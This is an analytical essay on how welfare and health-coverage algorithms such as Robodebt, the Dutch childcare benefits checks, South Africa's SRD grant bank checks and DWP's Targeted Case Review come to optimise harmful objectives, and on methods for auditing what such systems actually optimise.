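Suppose a parent had received €20,000 and could not account for €200. A proportionate demand would be for €200, but the full repayment rule required the parent to return all €20,000. Most of C in such a case comes from that rule, which a test of the algorithm's accuracy would not examine.

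Full repayment can also cause a harm to be counted as a gain. If an office counts all the money it reclaims as a success, a wrongful demand that brings in R euros adds R to its results. The expected value of acting becomes pB + (1 − p)R, which is positive however small the chance that the parent did anything wrong.

Families lost more than the benefit. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected parents. That figure does not show how many of the removals the scandal caused. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million in parents' debts and arrears, most of it connected to the scandal. About €160 million of this went to private creditors, whose losses would not have appeared in the tax office's accounts.

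The algorithm was only one cause. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (DutchNews.nl, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The scandal brought down Mark Rutte's government (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the failures serious and systemic but concluded that the rule of law had eventually worked (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021). The correction came after parents had been losing benefits for well over a decade.

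More than 69,000 parents applied for redress, and the government had assessed their applications by the end of 2025. The official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, lists the aims as recognising the injustice, compensating parents for mistakes, paying for damage and helping families to move on. Money has not been enough for every family, and a committee reviewing the process estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 families needed broader help from a care provider (NL Times, 2025).

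The number of victims is still disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Each received €30,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The number of applications, or even of payments, is therefore a poor measure of how many people the tax office wronged.

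### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa the harm came from wrongful refusals. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. The grant now pays R370 (about $23) a month, up from R350. In April 2022 new regulations required everyone to apply online and gave an automated bank check priority over conflicting records.

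Twala (2025), the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes two checks on grant applicants, both written as rules in code. One checked applicants against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. The other added up the money that had entered an applicant's bank account that month, and the social security agency refused the grant if the total exceeded a threshold, now R624.

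The bank check used deposits as a proxy for having enough to live on, but deposits could include temporary loans or money the applicant had received on someone else's behalf (Wits University, *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). The databases still listed people after their circumstances had changed.

Nobody knows exactly how many eligible people the checks excluded. The organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice (a think tank) and #PayTheGrants (a campaign group), relied on a 2021 estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, were wrongly refused. The judge did not adopt this estimate, which predates the 2022 rules. If the estimate was right, eligible people were missing out on about R19 billion a year, which appeared in the government's accounts only as unspent money.

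The new rules also coincided with a fall in applications, from 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so an auditor who looked only at how the system treated applicants would have seen no change, even though 5.3 million fewer people were approved. Some of those 5.3 million may have been ineligible under the new rules, because the government had also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. It raised the threshold to R624 later that year after a legal challenge.

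The parties agreed that even among approved applicants, between 10% and 15% went unpaid each month. The agency blamed early problems with the system and incorrect bank details.

The government argued that a scheme of this size needed checks to prevent fraud and that wrongly refused applicants could appeal. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but held that they had to be reasonable and fair. He found that the government had kept using databases it knew to be unreliable, and that both checks served to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

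Twala declared both automated checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only rule and a ban on submitting new evidence in appeals. He limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments. He also gave the government four months to produce plans for paying approved applicants on time and for raising the grant and its income threshold.

The ban on new evidence undermines the government's reliance on appeals. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the organisations told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed and that the databases had a 33% error rate. These figures come from one side of the case. Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it is not evidence that the refusals were correct, because applicants could not submit documents that might have shown the refusals were wrong.

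Twala granted leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that counsel for the social development department and the agency admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but argued that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury said the changes the organisations wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the grant and the threshold rise, so it is not an estimate of the cost of more accurate checks.

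The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The agency still checks applicants' bank accounts every month. The IEJ, a think tank, claims in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury is also pressing the agency to use similar checks for child, disability and old-age grants.

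### Prices and limits

An office that leaves a family's fear or hunger out of C values these harms at zero, which is the one figure that is certainly wrong. This is true even if, as officials may object, nobody can put a price on them.

The office can improve its decisions without an exact estimate of the harm. Under the cut-off rule, a check stops being worthwhile when C exceeds pB / (1 − p), which is 2.5 units for the 300 claims that scored 0.20, with B equal to 10. Staff time accounts for 1 unit of C, so the city only has to decide whether wrongly investigating a family does more than 1.5 units of harm, or 15% of the gain from a correct check. People who disagree about the exact amount of harm might still agree that it is above 1.5 units.

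Governments also put a price on such harms when they compensate people for them. The Dutch payments of €30,000 or more are a rough measure, set after years of damage. If an office expected to gain €3,000 from each correct accusation and to pay €30,000 for each wrong one, it would make an accusation only when the probability of being correct was above 30,000/33,000, or about 0.91.

A stronger objection is that some harms should not have a price at all, because a large enough saving could justify any harm that has one. Someone who believes that people have a right to food would say that the state may not knowingly refuse an eligible person, however much money that would save. In an optimisation problem, such a right would be a constraint, which rules out certain actions whatever their benefits.

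Constraints have weaknesses too. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best solution often lies at the limit. A developer who must include a minimum number of low-rent homes will tend to build exactly that number, because the constraint gives no reason to build more. A limit can also be too strict. They note that the safest car is one that never moves. Similarly, the surest way never to refuse an eligible person is to pay everyone who applies. The South African Treasury argued that abandoning the bank check would lead to paying everyone.

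Limits therefore work best for conduct that an office can control. It can promise never to reclaim more than it overpaid and always to consider new evidence in an appeal. Because it cannot rule out every mistake, it still needs to weigh the harm of the errors that remain.

The South African judgment uses both approaches. The constitution requires the state to realise the right to social assistance progressively, "within its available resources", so cost is relevant to the right itself. Twala struck down the automated checks despite a government estimate that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion a year. But he left the government to propose a new amount for the grant after considering inflation and the poverty line. The Treasury argues in its appeal that even this goes too far, because it lets a court direct how the government spends its money.

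## How harmful objectives come to be chosen

There are two common explanations for why organisations choose harmful objectives. One is convenience, where designers predict something because their data happen to record it. The other is self-interest, where the objective benefits the operator (the organisation running the system) at the expense of the people scored. Designers who chose a harmful objective for convenience may replace it when shown evidence of harm and a better alternative, but an operator that saves money with the objective has a reason to keep it.

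### Working with the data at hand

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, one of the paper's two authors worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. The researcher conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives, and took over 400 pages of field notes.

The project it describes belonged to a subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold them to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of "better" changed as the work went on:

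1. The business staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would finance which person.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525.
4. Different suppliers used overlapping ranges. Analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team settled on predicting whether each score was above 500.

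Even that proved too hard, because many people had scores in the range that straddled 500, and the models sorted them little better than chance. Free outside data did not help, and the team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it helped. The company halted the project two months later.

The change of label would have mattered to borrowers. Under the original plan, CarCorp could have sent a person with a score of 480 to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the final plan, dealers might never have seen that person's details, even if they had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the original plan was fairer, since a model trained on dealers' decisions would also have learned their prejudices. The team discussed data, cost and accuracy, but not the ethical implications of either plan.

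This is one project that never went into use, although the researchers saw similar behaviour in others at the company. It is good evidence that a label can change for practical reasons, as with the cut-off at 500, without anyone intending to exclude people. But the goal left borrowers out because of CarCorp's business interests. From the start, the company wanted to keep its dealers, who paid it, and borrowers' chances of getting a loan mattered only as far as they helped with that.

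Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same behaviour in other fields. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen target variables in past projects. They also gave the data scientists a new modelling problem and watched them choose a target for it.

"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is available. Textbooks on measurement advise researchers to define a construct, design a way to measure it and then collect data. The data scientists usually had to work with data that somebody had already collected for another purpose. They tried a target, checked how well it worked and revised it, weighing five criteria:

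- validity
- simplicity
- predictability, or how accurately a model can predict it
- portability
- the resources it requires.

Only the first of these is about whether the target is the right one. When a model could not predict a valid target well, a team might replace it with another, which Guerdan and colleagues call swapping. CarCorp's team replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores as its target because it lacked the data it needed. Another strategy, composing, combines several outcomes into one target to cover more of what the team cares about. Some teams abandoned a project when no available target was good enough.

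The 15 data scientists interviewed often acknowledged that their targets were imperfect, so ignorance does not fully explain bad labels. Guerdan and colleagues think advice on measurement will have little effect unless it fits the constraints data scientists work under. A sample this small cannot show how common it is to use targets known to be imperfect, and the interviewees may not know why their employers chose a goal.

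### Telling convenience from interest

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* also describes a case where the goal itself serves the operator. Some American universities use predictions to decide which discounts will attract the most profitable students. Suppose a university has $20,000 a year for scholarships. It can pay the full tuition of one poor student or offer $5,000 to each of four wealthier students, who will then pay the other $15,000. The second choice brings in an extra $240,000 over four years, and better data on the poor student's ability would not change that.

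An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the operator changes the objective once someone has shown that it does harm. An operator that chose a label for convenience has little reason to defend it when a better one is available. Because this test is based on conduct, the auditor doesn't need emails or minutes showing what the designers knew.

Invented numbers show how much the answer can reveal. Suppose an auditor thinks both explanations are equally likely. The auditor also expects 80% of operators who chose a label for convenience to replace it within a year of seeing good evidence, compared with 20% of those who benefit from it. If the label is still in use after a year, the probability of interest rises to

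0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

If a court orders the change, both kinds of operator will comply, so compliance reveals nothing about why they chose the label.

The test is fair only if the evidence reached someone with the power to act and a workable alternative existed. CarCorp, for example, could not have used dealers' decisions even if its staff had wanted to. An auditor should also check whether the objective itself changed, because a clearer letter or a new helpline may help people but leaves the objective in place. The strongest evidence against self-interest as the explanation is a voluntary change that costs the operator money.

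By this standard, the evidence on Optum is incomplete, because the company helped test a better label but has not shown that it adopted one.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt recovered alleged overpayments of welfare benefits. It used fixed rules and did not learn from data. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax office records.

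Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office generally had only a total for the year. The scheme therefore divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 over thirteen fortnights, then loses their job and spends the next thirteen on benefits with no earnings. Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is $600 a fortnight for a person with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in a fortnight.

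| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $200 |

The person reported everything correctly and received the right amount. Averaging makes it look as though they were overpaid by $400 in each of thirteen fortnights, a debt of $5,200. The department also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts, which would bring this one to $5,720.

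Averaging earnings over a year gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their earnings have stopped or fallen. Averaging counts some of the wages they earned while working as income in the months when they were claiming, so in these cases its errors favour the government.

The department had long used tax records to find possible overpayments, but staff usually investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking an employer for payslips. They did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Robodebt left it to recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes from payslips that were years old. If a recipient did not reply or could not find the evidence, the department could use the average as their income. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week.

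The Australian government planned for savings from the start. In its 2015–16 federal budget, it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare integrity measures that included the scheme, and later budgets extended it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging or the need to change the law. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts.

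More warnings came once the scheme was running. Recipients described false debts in the press from late 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the scheme's fairness and transparency in April 2017, and the department improved its letters and website. That year a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court.

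The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and agreed to A$112 million in compensation, then to a further settlement of A$475 million in September 2025. According to the Commission, budgets had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion. The scheme saved about A$0.4 billion and cost nearly A$1 billion to run and unwind.

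Officials used annual totals because they already had them, but convenience does not explain why they continued for almost five years after the first legal warning. Staff still had a workable alternative, which was to ask employers for payslips, but it was slower and would have put at risk the savings officials had promised. The test therefore points to interest, even though the scheme eventually lost money, because officials were protecting those savings. Interest was not the only cause, since the Commission also blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice".

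### Britain's savings target

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has also committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030–31, according to a ministerial answer of 22 October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). In an earlier statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026), the government described the purpose as paying the right people the right amount at the right time.

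Much of the work is Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. A reviewer asks the claimant for evidence, then interviews them by telephone. The claimant has two weeks to send the evidence and may have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. The programme has its own aim of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030. That figure covers a different period, so the two figures cannot be meaningfully added.

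The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures the success of this programme, and of its work on fraud and error as a whole, mainly by estimated savings. If a reviewer finds that someone has been overpaid £100 a month for six months, DWP counts the £600, less the share it does not expect to recover. It then adds an estimate of what it would have continued to overpay, which is £1,200 if it assumes another 12 months.

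The calculation also includes indirect effects, such as when a claimant is suspected of closing their claim because of counter-fraud activity. Some of these claimants may have been hiding something, but others may have been entitled to the money and found the process too difficult or frightening, in which case a harm would be counted as a saving.

The reviews have become less productive as the programme has grown, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The last column below shows the savings per review.

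| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Estimated savings | Savings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | £37 million | £1,530 |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | £230 million | £1,140 |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | £901 million | £980 |

In the last of these years, reviewers found nothing wrong in about 736,000 of the claims they examined. One would expect the success rate to fall if the department checked the riskiest claims first and then worked down the list. Error in Universal Credit was also becoming less common, so checking lower-risk claims may not explain the whole fall.

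The programme had saved £581 million or £1,168 million by March 2025, depending on when the savings are counted. The lower figure follows the government's budget accounts, which leave out prevented payments that would have been made in later years. On that basis, the programme would need to save an average of about £2.6 billion a year to reach £13.6 billion, compared with £478 million in 2024–25. Savings from past reviews will help, and the programme was still growing in 2024–25, but a gap this large puts pressure on managers to review more claims or look for larger overpayments.

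The programme may not be much better than chance at finding incorrect claims. The National Audit Office compared the programme's 20% success rate with the 24% that DWP found in a random sample for its annual statistics. DWP replied that the sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. It also says that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. DWP reviews some claims at random within the programme, so it could settle the matter by publishing the results for random and targeted claims, using the same minimum error for both.

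### A model to choose the claims

In December 2024 a minister said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select Universal Credit claims for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The department relied on simple rules and random selection. By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

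A month before that report, the October answer to the UK Parliament said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a model can select a claim for an ordinary review and the reviewer can then refer it to the fraud team.

If the model's label counts only overpayments, as the French model's does, the model will suit the savings target but give underpaid claimants no priority.

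Since 2022, DWP has used an earlier machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. Its own analysis for 2024–25 found that the model referred older claimants and people who were not UK nationals more often than the accuracy of those referrals justified. The department could test only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional questionnaire.

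DWP kept the model, saying it was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk and that continuing was reasonable and proportionate. The National Audit Office reports savings of £4.4 million over three years but no separate figure for the model's costs. The typical delay for a flagged request was one day, so the department could argue that the harm was small. It also promised to work on the disparities.

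The department has made at least one change in response to complaints. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reported that a senior official told MPs the department had stopped pausing claims during these checks after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. The auditors later reported that the advance itself is still on hold until a caseworker responds. The change reduced the harm of a wrong flag but did not alter the model's purpose.

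Some claimants have suffered much more than a day's delay. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. She attempted suicide during this period, and her doctor warned DWP about the risk. The department is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but it started a second within three months and a third in November 2026, less than six months after the second ended.

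An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints, one about wrong advice and one about ignored requests for support, and recommended payments of £250 and £100. DWP apologised and told her that she would face no more reviews. Correcting her case does not change how DWP selects and repeats reviews for everyone else. One case cannot show how often such problems occur. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process.

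On this evidence the test gives a mixed result. DWP has softened some consequences and published information it used to withhold, but savings remain its main measure of success. Parliament has added to the pressure. According to a UK Parliament record, officials told a committee in December 2025 that a forecast overpayment rate of 2.8% would be the lowest since tax credits were introduced. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that target not ambitious enough, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

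### Disability budgets and health cover

Australia plans to use an algorithm in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's care and equipment. *Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that a computer program would calculate a person's budget from a standard assessment, and that staff would have little or no discretion to change the result. Governments had already agreed to slow the growth of the scheme's costs.

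Weisenberger argues in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (2026) that taking people out of the process will damage lives. Supporters can reply that a formula is more consistent than individual planners. The change is still only planned, so nobody can yet say how the government will respond to evidence of harm. An early sign will be whether anyone has the power to raise a budget when an assessment shows that a person needs more than the formula provides. If nobody does, that person will be left with too little funding.

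In the United States, some companies that review requests for medical treatment earn more when they refuse them. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, uses technology companies to check requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste. It pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avert, though their pay also depends on measures of quality. Only a clinician can refuse a request.

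Suppose a company receives 10% of what it saves. Wrongly refusing a $20,000 treatment earns it $2,000, and approving the treatment earns nothing. If patients successfully appeal one wrongful refusal in ten, and the company loses its fee on those, it still earns an average of $1,800 per wrongful refusal. Medicare would have to charge a penalty of $18,000 for each overturned refusal to remove that gain. If patients successfully appealed half of the wrongful refusals, a $2,000 penalty would be enough. Whether a penalty removes the incentive therefore depends on how many patients appeal as well as on its size.

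A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a similar conflict of interest, except that the insurer itself gains from refusals. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors, that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The 90% figure does not give the error rate for all refusals, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

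### When saving money and paying correctly agree

Operators have a reasonable case for checking claims. Public money is limited, and DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending. Common causes in Universal Credit were undeclared earnings, partners and savings. DWP describes its reviews as a way to stop overpayments growing into larger debts, and says they also find claimants who were underpaid.

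The figures for Targeted Case Review give this argument some support. The programme cost about £358 million in its first three years, against estimated savings of £1,168 million, a return of about 3.3 to 1. The £810 million surplus comes to about £890 for each of the roughly 906,000 reviews that found no error. If the savings estimate is sound and a pound saved counts as a pound gained, the programme is worthwhile unless a review does more than £890 of harm, on average, to a correctly paid claimant. The harm may well be smaller for most people, though it was surely much greater for the woman in Bristol.

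The return is lower than the department had planned. It initially expected £7 for every £1 spent, according to Beyond the Vote. A similar programme for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, would cost £60 million to £70 million a year and save £30 million to £190 million, so the department could spend more than it saved.

Savings and correct payment can also diverge. Let O be the overpayments that a programme stops, U the underpayments it corrects, and W the money it wrongly stops paying to people who are entitled to it. If the operator counts every payment it stops as a saving and ignores underpayments, then

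recorded savings = O + W

reduction in payment error = O + U − W

Suppose one review stops a £1,000 overpayment, another corrects a £1,000 underpayment, and a third causes an eligible person to give up £4,000 in benefits. The operator records savings of £5,000 from the first and third reviews, but the total error in its payments has risen by £2,000. Savings are a good guide to accuracy only when the amounts of benefits wrongly lost and underpayments corrected are both small.

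Beyond the Vote reports that officials' own mistakes in Britain caused benefit overpayments of £1.0 billion and underpayments of £1.2 billion in 2024–25. If the Department for Work and Pensions corrected all of them, it would remove £2.2 billion of error but spend a net £0.2 billion more on benefits. A manager with a savings target would see this as a loss. The National Audit Office's examination did not cover underpayments, so it could not show whether the department was neglecting them.

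An operator could show that its savings goal is compatible with correct decisions by publishing evidence on the following:

- **Errors in both directions.** It would report how much it paid out to people who had received too little, alongside the money it saved.
- **Savings that last.** It would subtract any saving that an appeal or complaint reversed, and publish how many people appealed.
- **People who dropped out.** It would follow up a random sample of people who closed their claims or missed a deadline during a review, and count a saving only if they were no longer eligible.
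- **Claims it did not select.** It would check a random sample of these by the same standard, to find out whom the system misses and whether targeting works.
- **Choices that cost money.** It would give examples of correcting a known error even though doing so raised spending.

DWP already has a basis for much of this. The *Background information and methodology note* to its annual statistics describes how staff check whether claimants in a representative sample received the correct amount. If savings rose and the sample showed lower rates of both underpayment and overpayment, the savings goal would look compatible with the stated aim. If savings rose while underpayments grew or eligible people left the system, the department would be meeting its target at claimants' expense.

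## Finding out what a system optimises

An operator that never publishes its goal still leaves evidence of it in its data, software and past decisions. An objective audit draws on this evidence. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, set out a procedure based on their work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. It has four steps:

1. Inventory: list every algorithm the organisation uses or is developing, and make one senior manager responsible for the list.
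2. Screen: write down what each algorithm should predict and what it does predict, then test whether the difference disadvantages any group.
3. Retrain: train the model on a label closer to the right one, or collect better data. If neither works, suspend the algorithm.
4. Prevent: document each algorithm's goal and performance, repeat the audits, and give staff a safe way to report concerns.

Even making an inventory of algorithms can be difficult, because staff may not think of a risk score as one. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore include any number shown to a decision-maker to inform a decision. They suggest searching a hospital's records for fields with names such as "score", "risk" or "index".

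### Writing down both targets

The screening step depends on a written comparison of the actual target (the model's label) with the ideal target (what the model should predict, given the decision it informs).

Finding out what a system actually predicts can take some investigation. In one example from the playbook, an auditor asks the head of a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told only that it predicts risk. The auditor then finds in the developer's promotional material that the software predicts a patient's medical costs over the next year. When asked what the score is for, the team explains that it uses the score to identify patients whose health is likely to get worse and enrol them in a programme of extra help. The ideal target is therefore health needs that extra help can reduce, which covers both how sick patients are and whether the programme would benefit them.

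The table gives other examples that Obermeyer and colleagues found in their work.

| Use of the algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Patients who choose not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients cannot get to the clinic |
| Preventing disease | New cases of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Doctors and hospitals differ in what they record |
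| Discharging patients from hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Limited mobility is a bigger problem for people on low incomes |
| Grading knee arthritis | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

### Why no automatic check can supply the ideal target

Software can compare a score with any column in a database, but it cannot work out which column the organisation ought to care about. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and use the same model to predict cost. One uses the predictions to plan its budget, and the other uses them to choose patients for extra care. Cost is a suitable label for planning a budget but the wrong one for choosing patients. Every automatic test would still give the same results at both hospitals, because they differ only in the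 decision they are making, which is not in the patient data.

Standard checks can find a different fault, where a model has the right target but predicts it badly for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mostly on White patients. An auditor might detect this by checking who was in the training data and whether errors differ by group. The care management software described earlier would have passed these checks, because it predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients.

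The decision also determines which mistakes matter most. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that ranked arriving patients partly by how many resources they were likely to use. A first assessment takes little time, but missing a critical illness can be fatal, so the audit focused on missed cases. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers translated the list into diagnoses and laboratory results. The existing ranking caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The test required this list, which only people who knew the work could provide.

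### Tests of the actual objective

Once an auditor has written down both targets, several tests can show how much they differ. The tests require very different levels of access.

| Test | What it can show | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with an outcome the model was not trained on | Whether people with the same score have the same need | Scores and an independent outcome for the same people |
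| Retrain the model on another label | Who would gain or lose a place | Training data that includes both labels |
| Change one input at a time | Which facts raise or lower the score | The model file, or a way to submit test cases |
| Read contracts, manuals and payment terms | The label, the threshold and what the operator rewards | The documents |
| Infer weights from past decisions | Whose gains, and which gains, the allocation favours | The decisions and estimates of how they affected people |

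**Comparing scores with another outcome.** The auditor sorts people into bands by score and calculates each group's average for the ideal target in each band. Within each band, the groups' averages should match. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several measures of health, because every measure has flaws.

In the invented city, the model predicts overpayments, but the city says it wants to pay everyone correctly. An auditor could ask staff to recheck 100 of the 900 unflagged claims, chosen at random. If 15 of those claimants had been underpaid, that would suggest about 135 underpayments among all the unflagged claims. The city would miss these even if its model predicted every overpayment.

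The independent outcome may be missing for the people who matter most. One health organisation wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar, but many had never had the test. Treating them as healthy would have overlooked patients who rarely saw a doctor. The organisation trained a model only on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high scores. The kits would help those patients, and the results would show whether the model works for untested patients.

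An auditor can retrain the system on a different label, keeping the same people, inputs and training method, and compare who ends up above the threshold. In the 2019 study of care management, changing the label in this way nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Few outsiders can repeat such a test because it requires the training data.

A newer tool, AEquity, can compare candidate labels using much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses records and then reconstructs them. AEquity trains the autoencoder on increasingly large samples from each group and estimates how many records it needs to learn that group's patterns. If the groups need very different numbers of records for the same label, the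 label may be picking out different kinds of people in each group.

They tried the tool on 1,024 patients, 3% of the health data available to them. The tool reports sample sizes as logarithms to base 2, so a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many records. With total costs as the label, the racial difference among high-risk patients was 0.47, or a factor of about 1.4. This difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions.

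The tool could give an organisation an early warning before it pays for a full dataset, but people still had to choose the labels and groups to compare. A small difference between groups suggests that a label selects similar patients from each, but it does not show that those are the patients the programme should help. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the tool needs clearly identified gold-standard labels and cannot pinpoint why a dataset is biased. They did not test for label bias in chest X-rays because they had no better labels to compare.

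**Changing the inputs.** An auditor can submit the same case twice with one fact changed and see whether the score changes. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works, but the test shows only which facts affect the score. A score that rises with each hospital visit might be predicting cost, illness or death.

**Reading the documents.** A manual or sales brochure may state which label the model was trained to predict, and payment terms can reveal an incentive that no test of the model would detect. The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, receive a share of the spending they prevent. But documents may describe what an organisation meant to do rather than what it did. The code for Rotterdam's welfare model included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city later confirmed that it had not used the script.

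### Inferring priorities from past decisions

Some allocations have no label to inspect, or the label reveals little about whose welfare the operator values. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) work backwards from the allocation to the weights a government would have to give different people and outcomes for its observed ranking to make sense.

Suppose an agency gives two households equal priority for a grant that would raise consumption by €100 in the first and €50 in the second. Equal priority implies that each euro gained by the second household counts twice as much as a euro gained by the first. Someone who saw only the ranking would think the agency was neutral.

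The general method has two stages. The researchers first estimate how much the programme would change each outcome for each household, ideally from a randomised trial. They then write the value of including household i as

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a)

Here Δvᵢⱼ is the programme's effect on outcome j, such as consumption or health, and bⱼ is the value placed on that outcome. The term a is the value of giving the benefit regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight w(xᵢ) depends on characteristics xᵢ, such as income.

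If the government ranked one household above another, its ΔS was probably higher. The model allows for errors by treating the chance that household i comes ahead of all those ranked below it as

exp(ΔSᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ΔSₖ)

where the sum covers household i and every household below it. A computer then searches for the weights that make the whole observed ranking most probable.

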